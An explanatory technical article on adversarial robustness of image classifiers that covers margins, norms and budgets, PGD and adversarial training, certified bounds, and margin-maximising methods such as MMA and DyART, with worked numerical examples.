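# Training image classifiers to increase the smallest adversarial perturbation: methods, guarantees and tests

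## What is the smallest adversarial perturbation, and why train to make it larger?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose many adjustable numbers (the parameters) are learned from labelled examples. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest logit as the label.

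An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues first treated the effect as a security problem, in which an attacker solves a minimisation problem to evade a trained classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named it. The change is often too faint for a person to see, and according to Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, it can switch the label to any class the attacker chooses.

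Engineers have tried to protect classifiers by transforming or denoising the input, or by adding a detector for suspicious images. According to Brau and colleagues, these defences tended to work against the attacks that existed at the time, then fail against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. Training instead addresses the weakness in the network itself. If the smallest change that fools the network becomes large enough to be obvious, an attacker whose changes must stay invisible can no longer fool it.

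### The margin of an image

A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers, or equally a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one label to each region. The decision boundary runs between them, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines it as the set of points where the two highest class scores are equal. An adversarial perturbation is a step from the picture across this boundary, and the minimum adversarial perturbation is the shortest such step. Its length is the margin:

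margin(x, y) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the label of x + δ differs from y

Here x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change to the pixels, and ‖δ‖ the size of that change. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. An image that the network already misclassifies has a margin of zero, since no change is needed.

Machine-learning papers also use "margin" for the logit gap, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The logit gap is a difference between scores, while the margin in this section is a distance between images, and a large value of one does not imply a large value of the other.

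### Norms and budgets

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change. Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and ask whether an attacker can succeed without exceeding it.

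With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the best-known budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. On an image of 3,072 numbers, changing every value by the full eight steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a smaller overall perturbation but lets the attacker concentrate it on fewer values. The attacker could change every value by a little over two steps, or change a single value by half its range.

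*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, set the maximum perturbation at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for small colour images, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for large ones. For provable guarantees, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the usual ℓ2 radius as 36/255 (about 0.14) for networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity, and 1 for methods that classify many noisy copies of an image. Nearly all the results come from the same five datasets.

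| Dataset | Contents | Common budgets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 28×28 pixels, 10 classes | 0.1 or 0.3 in ℓ∞ |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 32×32, 10 classes | 8/255 in ℓ∞; 0.5 or 36/255 in ℓ2 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format, 100 classes | as for CIFAR-10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | colour photographs, 64×64, 200 classes | 36/255 in ℓ2 |
| ImageNet | over a million photographs, usually scaled to about 224×224, 1,000 classes | 4/255 in ℓ∞; 36/255, 1 or 3 in ℓ2 |

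Croce and colleagues say that the budgets should be small enough to leave the true label of every image unchanged. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked for recorded reasons for the customary values and found none. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which budgets that researchers had assumed to be imperceptible allowed visible changes. It seems best to treat the budgets as conventions that make results comparable. Resistance to small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes does not make a classifier safe in general, since an attacker can also rotate the picture or shift its colours.

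### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier the margin has a formula. Take two classes and a single score s = w·x + b: multiply each pixel value by a weight, add up the products and add a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. (If the classifier has two logits, s is the difference between them, so its size is the logit gap.)

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits that change to at most ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖, provided that the two norms are a matched pair. The partner of a norm is its dual. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values. In general ℓp pairs with ℓq where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some perturbation always reaches the limit exactly, so the cheapest way to bring the score to zero costs

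distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the general version. It holds as long as the altered image stays within the allowed pixel range.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the weights are w = (3, 4) and the score is 2. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which is perpendicular to the boundary. For ℓ∞, the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 2/7, about 0.286, and the attacker lowers both pixels by that amount.

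Multiplying w and b by ten raises both the score and the logit gap from 2 to 20, but the dual norm also grows tenfold, so the distance stays at 0.4. A network can therefore assign much higher confidence to its predictions without having a larger margin.

The formula also explains why classifiers are robust to random noise but fail under tiny deliberate changes. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01 with mixed signs, and gives an image a score of 1. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 30.72, so the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is about 0.033, close to 8/255. An attacker who chooses the direction of every pixel change can move the score by 1 at that distance and flip the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.02.

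### Attacks on networks, and training against them

A neural network has no such formula. Brau and colleagues report a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether any perturbation within a given budget works is NP-complete for the commonest kind of network, which in practice puts an exact answer out of reach for large ones. An attacker searches instead, and the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defence. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Each step computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel (the gradient), moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the allowed region if the move has overshot:

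x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

For an ℓ∞ budget, the return step Π is easy because it only has to move any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD takes many short steps because a network's gradient changes as the image changes. With a linear classifier, a single large step would be enough, since the best direction is the same everywhere.

PGD looks for any success within a fixed budget. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest success and so estimate the margin directly.

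Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the computer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed copies, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average over images of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, at a budget of 0.3 in ℓ∞. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% at 8/255. If training could find the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause, and drive it close to zero, no such perturbation would fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum from below, so the loss that training lowers may be smaller than the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points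 around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks would rarely find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

This objective does not include the margin. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same ε for images almost on the boundary and images far from it, unlike methods that train on the margin itself.

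### From one image to a test set

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. If the attack always finds a working perturbation when one exists, robust accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of images with margins above ε. A plot of robust accuracy against ε then starts at clean accuracy and falls each time ε reaches an image's margin, so it shows how the margins are distributed. Göpfert and colleagues proposed such plots, with errors in place of accuracy, as a replacement for results at a single budget.

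The area under the curve is the mean margin, counting misclassified images as zero, because each image raises the curve only at budgets below its margin. In a test set of five images, an image with a margin of 0.3 adds a strip 0.3 wide and one fifth high, and the areas of all the strips add up to the mean margin.

Suppose classifier A has margins of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 on five images, and classifier B has a margin of 0.35 on each.

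| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 40% | 0% |

A has the larger mean margin but much lower robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25. At a budget of 0.5, A has the higher robust accuracy. An image with a margin of 1.0 raises A's mean, although the excess over 0.25 makes no difference at that budget. Robust accuracy at 0.25, however, doesn't show that all of B's images have margins only just above 0.25. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) treats a rise in either measure as an improvement in robustness, but the two measures can rank classifiers differently, as they do for A and B at a budget of 0.25.

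Trained networks can also have a larger mean margin while making more mistakes on clean images. Ding and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks at eight ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. The network adversarially trained at 16/255 had a higher average robust accuracy over the eight budgets than the one trained at 8/255 (23.2% against 20.0%). But it had lower accuracy at 4/255 (58.0% against 67.7%) and on clean images (68.9% against 85.1%), where it made about twice as many mistakes. The area under each accuracy curve, with straight lines joining the measured points, gives an estimated mean margin of roughly 8.8/255 for the network trained at 16/255 and 8.1/255 for the other.

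Risse and colleagues compared four defended CIFAR-10 networks and found that their ranking changed with the perturbation budget. Under attack at a budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the lowest error, 38%, while a network trained with a method by Wong and Kolter had an error of 43%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network had the highest error, 92%, and the Wong and Kolter network had the lowest, 73%. Of 22 conference papers they examined, 12 gave results for only one budget.

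More recent networks show some of the same instability. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks over a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved five or more places as the budget changed. In ℓ∞ they found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed beyond the standard budget, so a ranking at 8/255 or 4/255 is less arbitrary than the toy example might suggest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the whole curve, out to the budget at which accuracy reaches zero, and giving the mean or median distance if there is room for only one number. The curve is much more informative than the single number, because a mean easily hides a cluster of near-zero margins.

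### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Real attacks are imperfect, so they give only upper bounds on the margin, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If an attack changes the label with a perturbation of size 0.05, the margin is at most 0.05. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that a better attack might succeed where another fails, so a failed attack at 0.05 doesn't show that the margin is larger than 0.05.

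A certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. It is a proof, computed for a particular network and image, that no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's label. That size is the certified radius, and certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labeled images because a certificate shows only that the label is stable, and a network can have a large certified radius around an image it mislabels.

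The two-pixel classifier with w = (3, 4) and score 2 shows both kinds of error. Its true ℓ2 margin is 0.4. A clumsy attacker who changes only the first pixel needs to lower it by 2/3, and so reports 0.667. A cautious prover who knows only that the score changes at most 8 times as fast as the image (the true figure is 5) can guarantee 2/8 = 0.25. At a budget of 0.5 the clumsy attack fails and the classifier looks safe, which it is not. At a budget of 0.3 the classifier is safe and the prover cannot show it. In general:

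certified radius ≤ margin ≤ smallest perturbation found by attack

Likewise, on a test set, the true share of images with margins above ε is at least the certified accuracy and at most the robust accuracy under any real attack.

A reported rise in robust accuracy therefore doesn't show that the margins grew. The new training method may only have made adversarial perturbations harder for that attack to find. Certified accuracy can also rise without larger margins, if the proof gives a tighter lower bound on them, but the guarantee still holds.

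The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared certified lower bounds in ℓ∞ with the smallest perturbations that PGD could find on ten MNIST images. The perturbations PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times the certified radius for networks trained with a provable bound.

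## How can training push the decision boundary away from each image?

Training usually lowers a loss by gradient descent, which takes small steps based on the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. Training on the margin in the same way requires the derivative of the margin with respect to each parameter.

Write g(x, θ) for the logit gap of image x in a network with parameters θ. In this notation, the margin of a correctly classified image is

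R(θ) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which g(x + δ, θ) = 0

The parameters θ affect the margin only through the condition that the perturbation must cause a misclassification. In adversarial training, θ appears in the loss, and the region that the attack searches, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, doesn't depend on θ. Danskin's theorem therefore allows the gradient to be computed by finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed, and differentiating the loss there. Ding and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to the margin, because the set of allowed perturbations changes with θ. The same method would give a derivative of zero, since the length of a fixed perturbation doesn't depend on θ.

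### Estimates from a straight line

The early methods replaced the network with something that has a formula. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximated each logit near the image by a straight line, using its gradient at the unmodified image. The distance formula for linear classifiers then gives, for the correct class y and a rival class i,

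estimated distance = [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] / (dual norm of ∇z_y(x) − ∇z_i(x))

where z stands for a logit and ∇ for its gradient with respect to the pixels. Their loss is a hinge, max(0, γ − estimated distance). It penalises an image for falling short of a target distance γ and costs nothing beyond that. If the network misclassifies the image, the estimated distance is negative and the penalty exceeds γ, because the boundary has to pass the image and then move a further γ away. They take the sum or the maximum of these penalties over the rival classes, and can apply the same loss to the intermediate values inside the network as well as to the pixels. On CIFAR-10 they set γ to at least 5,000, while the estimated distance from test images to the boundary averaged about 100, so the hinge can seldom have switched off.

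A linear estimate of the margin, made at the clean image, can be very inaccurate. Suppose the gap at distance t from an image, in the attacker's best direction, is 1 − t − 6t². At the image, the gap is 1 and falls at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, so the linear estimate is 1. But the gap falls faster further out and reaches zero at t = 1/3, so the estimate is three times the true margin. A hinge with γ = 0.5 that uses this estimate would give the image zero loss, even though its true margin is below 0.5.

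An attack called DeepFool refines a linear estimate of the decision boundary by repeating it. It steps to the estimated boundary, makes a new linear estimate there, and continues until the label changes. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) includes the length of the DeepFool perturbation in the training loss. Each step is a formula in the network's outputs and gradients, so the sum of the steps is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) develops the method further, with up to six steps per image.

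Repeated steps help when the first one falls short of the boundary. If the gap is 3 − 4t + t², the boundary is at t = 1, and successive steps reach 0.75, 0.975 and 0.9997. But in the earlier example, the first step lands at t = 1, far beyond the boundary at 1/3. DeepFool stops there because the label has already changed, and it returns a perturbation three times as long as needed.

The calculation is also slow and uses a lot of memory. Each DeepFool step contains a gradient, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives. Yan and colleagues report that each pass through the training images was 6 to 14 times slower than in ordinary training and used two to four times the memory. Elsayed and colleagues avoided second derivatives by treating the denominator of their estimate as a constant when updating the parameters, and their training took only about 20% to 60% longer than usual.

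Any such method also needs a rule for weighting each image's margin. The plain average is a poor choice, as Yan and colleagues showed with two classes of points in a plane. One class lay in a thin vertical strip at horizontal position −1, with heights from −4 to 2. The other lay at +1, with heights from −2 to 4. A vertical line halfway between them separates the classes and leaves every point about 1 away. But if the classes are equal in size and distances count as negative for points on the wrong side, the average distance from a linear boundary depends only on the centres of the two classes. It is largest when the boundary is tilted to lie at right angles to the line joining those centres. The average distance is then about 1.41, but a sixth of the points are on the wrong side.

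Yan and colleagues got roughly this tilted line when they trained on the plain average, and a nearly vertical line when they trained only on the smallest margins in each batch. Their 2019 method therefore counts the margin of a correctly classified image only if it is the smallest for its class in the batch and among the smallest fifth of the batch overall. The penalty is exp(−c × length), where c is a positive constant, so it falls as the margin grows, and fastest where the margin is small. For a misclassified image, DeepFool looks for the shortest step to the correct label, and training aims to shorten that step.

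### The exact gradient of the margin

The margin does have an exact derivative, and it needs no formula for the margin itself. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to x, and change the parameters by a tiny amount dθ. The nearest boundary point then shifts by some dx̂. The gap is zero at the nearest boundary point both before and after the change, so the two effects on it must cancel:

∇x g · dx̂ + ∇θ g · dθ = 0

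Here ∇x g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the pixels and ∇θ g is its gradient with respect to the parameters, both evaluated at x̂.

The other ingredient is that x̂ is the nearest such point. If sliding along the boundary could bring it closer to x, it would not be the nearest. The gradient of the distance ‖x̂ − x‖ with respect to x̂, call it n, must therefore point exactly opposite to ∇x g. In ℓ2 this means that the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle. So ∇x g = −k n for some positive number k. The gradient of a norm always has a dual norm of 1, which makes k equal to the dual norm of ∇x g. The change in the margin is then

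dR = n · dx̂ = −(∇x g · dx̂) / k = (∇θ g · dθ) / k

and therefore

∇θ R = ∇θ g(x̂, θ) / (dual norm of ∇x g(x̂, θ))

The numerator is how much an update raises the gap at the old boundary point, and the denominator is how steeply the gap falls with distance at that point. If an update raises the gap by 0.1 where it falls by 2 per unit of distance, the boundary moves 0.05 farther from the image. If the gap falls by 10 per unit, the same rise moves the boundary by only 0.01.

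Ding and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth norms. (Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but their algorithm moves the parameters in the right direction.) Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended it to ℓ∞ in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. The ℓ∞ case needs a separate argument because the norm has no gradient when several pixels tie for the largest change, as many usually do at the nearest boundary point. Any pixel that has moved by less than the full amount must have no effect on the gap, to first order. Otherwise the attacker could move it further without increasing the ℓ∞ distance and reach the boundary sooner. The remaining pixels all move together as the margin changes, and adding up their effects on the gap gives the ℓ1 norm of ∇x g, which is the dual norm in the formula.

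The derivation assumes that the gap is differentiable at x̂ and that x̂ moves smoothly as the parameters change. The most common networks are piecewise linear and have kinks where the gap may not be differentiable. For these networks, Ding and colleagues give the weaker result that, if x̂ is unique, a suitable small update that raises the gap at x̂ still increases the margin.

If an image is a single pixel with value x = 1, and the logit gap is 2x − θ with θ = 0.8, then the gap is zero at x = 0.4 and the margin is 0.6. At the boundary, the gap changes by −1 per unit of θ and by 2 per unit of x, so the derivative of the margin with respect to θ is −1/2. Lowering θ from 0.8 to 0.6 should therefore increase the margin by 0.1. The boundary moves to x = 0.3, which makes the margin 0.7, as predicted.

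The same example shows how Elsayed and colleagues' shortcut can overestimate the gain in margin. Let the slope be a parameter too, so that the gap is ax − θ with a = 2. Raising a and θ by 10% each leaves the boundary at 0.4 and the margin at 0.6, and the exact gradient correctly gives no change. The shortcut evaluates the gap at the clean image, where it rises from 1.2 to 1.32, and divides by the old slope of 2, which gives a false gain of 0.06. Part of each training step can therefore go into making the logits larger without moving the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues tried both the shortcut and the exact gradient on MNIST and found little difference in accuracy, but Yan and colleagues, using their own loss on the same dataset, did clearly better with the exact gradient.

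### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Ding and colleagues' algorithm, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, starts from this objective:

minimise over θ: [ the sum of max(0, d_max − margin) over correctly classified images ] + β × [ the sum of the ordinary loss over misclassified images ]

The first part of the loss is again a hinge, but it uses the margin itself instead of a linear estimate. It pushes the boundary away from an image until the margin reaches d_max. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, and a small change in the parameters leaves it at zero, so the hinge gives no gradient. The second part therefore trains the network to classify such an image correctly first, and β sets the balance between the two parts. The CIFAR-10 experiments in ℓ∞ used d_max values of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255. These exceed the usual 8/255 because d_max is an upper limit that an image's margin need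 not reach.

For each batch of images, the computer goes through the following steps:

1. It classifies the unmodified images and separates the correctly classified ones from the rest.
2. For each correctly classified image, it runs PGD with a budget stored for that image, taking 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.
3. It keeps the direction of the resulting perturbation and searches along it for the length at which the image reaches the boundary. If PGD changed the label, that length is shorter than the PGD perturbation. If PGD failed, the search covers longer perturbations, up to 1.05 times d_max. The search is a bisection: it halves the interval ten times, each time keeping the half that contains the crossing.
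4. It stores the length as the image's budget for the next pass. If the length is below d_max, it adds the perturbed copy to the training batch.
5. It updates the parameters to lower the loss on the clean images and on the perturbed copies.

Training stores a budget for each image because PGD requires one before it can start, and the right budget differs from image to image. An image's margin on the previous pass is a sensible first guess. All images start with the same small budget, such as 0.1 for MNIST in ℓ∞, and their budgets then diverge.

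Neither the search nor the update uses the logit gap itself. The gap depends on the highest rival logit, and when a different class becomes the closest rival, its gradient jumps. Ding and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They replaced the maximum with a smooth function of all the rival logits:

soft gap = z_y − log( the sum of exp(z_j) over all rival classes j )

The loss is the negative of the soft gap. The soft gap is never larger than the true gap, and with ten classes it is smaller by at most log 9, about 2.2. For example, if the correct class has a logit of 3 and the other nine each have a logit of 1, the true gap is 2 but the soft gap is about −0.2. The soft boundary, where the soft gap is zero, therefore lies closer to the image than the real boundary, and pushing it out raises a lower bound on the margin.

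MMA updates the network using cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient equals the gradient of the soft loss multiplied by the total probability on the wrong classes. At the soft boundary this probability is exactly one half for every image, so a gradient step to lower the cross-entropy there is the same as a half-size step to raise the soft gap.

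The algorithm described so far has a defect that weakens its own attack during training. Ding and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on 50 training images and 50 test images, kept the perturbations that failed to fool the network, and computed the loss at points between each clean image and its perturbed copy. In a network trained on the MMA objective alone, the loss barely changed between the two images, and it was flatter than in an adversarially trained network. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a flat loss surface makes it less effective, and a weak attack during training gives a poor estimate of the nearest boundary point.

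Ding and colleagues added the ordinary loss on all clean images to strengthen the attack used in training, rather than to preserve ordinary accuracy. The added term lowers the loss at the clean image, so PGD has a steeper slope to follow towards the boundary. With this change, most of the loss curves became more tilted. Ding and colleagues chose weights of 1/3 for the ordinary loss and 2/3 for the MMA loss after comparing three settings in early CIFAR-10 experiments, and kept those weights for all their other experiments.

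### Dynamics-Aware Robust Training

An update that lengthens the margins of some images can shorten those of others. Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to make the small margins win more of these conflicts. Its loss is the average cross-entropy on clean images plus λ times the average of a cost h(R), where

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R is below a cutoff r0, and 0 otherwise

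The loss decreases as the margin R grows, so minimizing the loss favors larger margins. It is also convex, so it decreases fastest when R is small. Its slope is −exp(−αR), so each image's margin gets weight exp(−αR) in training.

Suppose two images have weights of 1 and 0.5, and an update would shorten the first margin by 0.06 and lengthen the second by 0.1. The total loss would rise by 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, so gradient descent would not move in that direction. If both weights were 1, the loss would fall by 0.04, and training would shorten the margin of the first, more vulnerable image. Convexity makes this less likely but does not rule it out. If the second margin grew by 0.2, the update would lower the total loss even with the unequal weights.

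The shift is small at the settings Xu and colleagues used in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, α = 3 and r0 = 16/255. An image on the boundary has a weight of 1, and an image just inside the cutoff has a weight of exp(−3 × 16/255), or about 0.83. On Tiny-ImageNet, with α = 5 and r0 = 32/255, the weight just inside the cutoff is about 0.53. On CIFAR-10 at least, most of the priority for small margins seems to come from the cutoff, which gives zero weight to images with margins above r0.

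To find the nearest boundary point, DyART uses an adapted version of FAB, an attack that repeatedly projects onto a linear estimate of the boundary while staying close to the original image. The original FAB makes a separate estimate for each rival class. That means one backward pass through the network per class at every iteration, which is far too slow for training with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a soft boundary, with an extra setting β:

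soft gap = z_y − (1/β) × log( the sum of exp(β z_j) over all rival classes j )

The rival logits now form a single function, so each iteration needs only one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes. With β = 1, this is the soft gap in MMA. Xu and colleagues use β = 5. With ten classes, this reduces the largest possible difference between the soft gap and the true gap from 2.2 to 0.44. The image with a correct logit of 3 and nine rivals at 1 then has a soft gap of about 1.56, so it lies on the correct side of the soft boundary.

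An image has a soft margin only if its soft gap is positive, which is true of few images in an untrained network. DyART therefore begins with a burn-in period of ten epochs (passes through the training set) of ordinary training on clean images. Training after the burn-in went well when the burn-in used a learning rate of 0.1, but with a rate as small as 0.001, DyART sometimes drove clean accuracy very low at first and failed to train.

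MMA and DyART differ most in how they weight images. Both raise the soft gap at a boundary point, which is the right direction for any single image. But a batch update sums the directions for many images, and the sum follows the gradient of the total objective only if each image has the right weight. MMA doesn't divide by the dual norm of ∇x g. It therefore gives the same weight to an image where raising the gap by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.05 and to one where it moves the boundary by 0.01. DyART divides by the dual norm and also multiplies by the slope of the cost.

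| Method | Where it raises the gap | Weight on a correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | at the clean image | 1 / dual norm of the gap's input-gradient there, if the estimated distance is below γ |
| MMA | at a soft boundary point found by PGD and bisection | the same for every image with a measured margin below d_max |
| DyART | at a soft boundary point found by adapted FAB | exp(−αR) / dual norm of the soft gap's input-gradient there, if R is below r0 |

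(The table leaves out the overall constants and the separate loss on clean images.)

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested which of these differences matter. They started from Elsayed and colleagues' loss, applied only to the pixels, and added parts of DyART in several combinations, using a single network design on CIFAR-10. Replacing the linear estimate of the distance with the more accurate one from FAB didn't help. They concluded that an accurate gradient of the margin matters more than an accurate estimate of its size. That fits the derivation, since the shortcut gives the wrong direction even for a linear classifier, where the estimated distance is exact. But the experiment supports their conclusion only indirectly, because they never added the exact gradient on its own and inferred its importance from the difference between the partial versions and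 complete DyART.

### When the search misses the nearest boundary point

Everything above assumes that the search finds x̂, which no practical search can guarantee. In the earlier example, a single pixel at x = 1 had a boundary at 0.4. If the label also changes at 1.3, the margin is 0.3, but a search that goes downwards finds the boundary at 0.4 and gives a distance of 0.6. If training then moves that boundary to 0.3, that distance rises to 0.7 while the margin stays at 0.3. The margin could even shrink if the same update moved the upper boundary closer to x.

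Xu and colleagues point out that their formula still holds at a point that is only locally nearest, meaning that no neighboring boundary point is closer to the image. The formula then describes how fast that part of the boundary is moving, which they argue is still informative, especially when the distance is small. But it doesn't describe the movement of any closer part that the search missed.

MMA's search finds a point where the line in PGD's direction crosses the soft boundary. That point may not be even locally the nearest, because a slightly different direction may reach the boundary in a shorter distance. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may also return one of the later crossings. Raising the gap at such a point still pushes the boundary outwards along that line, but the margin grows only if the boundary also moves away from the image wherever it is closest.

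An overestimate can also remove an image from the margin part of the loss. This excludes images that are hard to attack with gradient methods, even if their true margins are small. MMA, for example, treats a failed search as a sign of a large margin. If d_max is 12/255 and the search finds nothing shorter, the margin loss does not push the boundary away from an image whose true margin is 6/255. The stored budget can carry the mistake into the next pass. DyART has the same weakness at its cutoff r0.

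As a partial safeguard, DyART keeps a point found during training only if the soft gap there is within 0.1 of zero and over 90% of the pixels with the largest change have moved in a direction that lowers the gap. About 95% of the points pass. For measurements outside training, where Xu and colleagues can run 100 iterations of FAB, they also require that over 80% of the remaining pixels have almost no effect on the gap. About 85% of the points then pass all three checks. They omit the third check during training because hardly any point passes it with the 20 iterations used there.

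That omission matters because the third check tests the condition that makes the ℓ1 norm the right divisor in ℓ∞. If pixels that have moved by less than the full amount still affect the gap, the attacker could use them to reach the boundary with a smaller perturbation, so the point is not even locally nearest. DyART's training weights therefore only approximate the exact ones in the formula. The checks also can't detect a closer part of the boundary in another direction.

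Ding and colleagues also used the same combination of PGD and bisection to choose which copy of each network to keep. They saved copies during training and chose the one with the largest average measured margin on 5,000 held-out images. That average can rise because the boundary has moved away from the images or because the loss surface has become harder for PGD to search.

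## Does ordinary adversarial training already enlarge the margin?

Ordinary adversarial training enlarges the margin on average. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during adversarial training with a fixed budget. Most margins started close to zero, and the average grew as training went on. But the average can grow while many individual margins stay small or shrink. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss within the budget, which does not always move the decision boundary farther from the image.

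### What a fixed-budget update guarantees

Ding and colleagues worked out how one adversarial training update affects the margin of one image. Their loss was the negative of the logit gap, so it is negative where the network gives the correct label, zero on the decision boundary and positive beyond it. If the highest loss within the budget ε is ρ before the update, the attacker can reach ρ with a perturbation no larger than ε. If the update lowers that maximum, reaching ρ takes a perturbation larger than ε, so the update has increased the smallest distance at which the loss reaches ρ.

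The margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the loss first reaches zero. Let ρ be the highest loss an attacker can reach with a perturbation of size at most ε. If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and an adversarial training update increases the margin itself. If ε is smaller, the attacker reaches ρ before the boundary, so the update increases a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the update increases only an upper bound.

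Suppose an attacker can perturb an image in one direction only, and the loss at distance t is t − 0.3, which makes the margin 0.3. Each update in this table lowers the highest loss within its budget:

| Budget | Highest loss within the budget | Loss at distance t after the update | Margin after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | falls from 0 to −0.05 | t − 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | falls from −0.2 to −0.25 | 2.5t − 0.5 | 0.2 |
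| 0.5 | falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | t − 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | (t − 0.2)/3 | 0.2 |

The two updates with a budget of 0.5 give the same training loss. The helpful one lowers the whole curve and moves the boundary away, while the harmful one flattens the curve and brings the boundary closer. Yet the upper bound, which is the distance at which the loss reaches 0.2, grows from 0.5 to 0.8 under the harmful update and only to 0.6 under the helpful one.

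The margin also shrinks in the row with a budget of 0.1, but it cannot fall below 0.1 because the loss stays negative everywhere within the budget. When the budget exceeds the margin, there is no such lower limit. For example, a loss curve that is flat at 0.1 would also lower the worst loss from 0.2 to 0.1, but the network would then mislabel the unmodified image.

Ordinary adversarial training uses cross-entropy, whose gradient points in the same direction as the soft gap's gradient, so a similar result holds approximately for the soft boundary. The analysis also assumes that the attack finds the worst perturbation and that the update lowers the worst loss for this particular image. Neither assumption is certain to hold when each update is computed for a whole batch.

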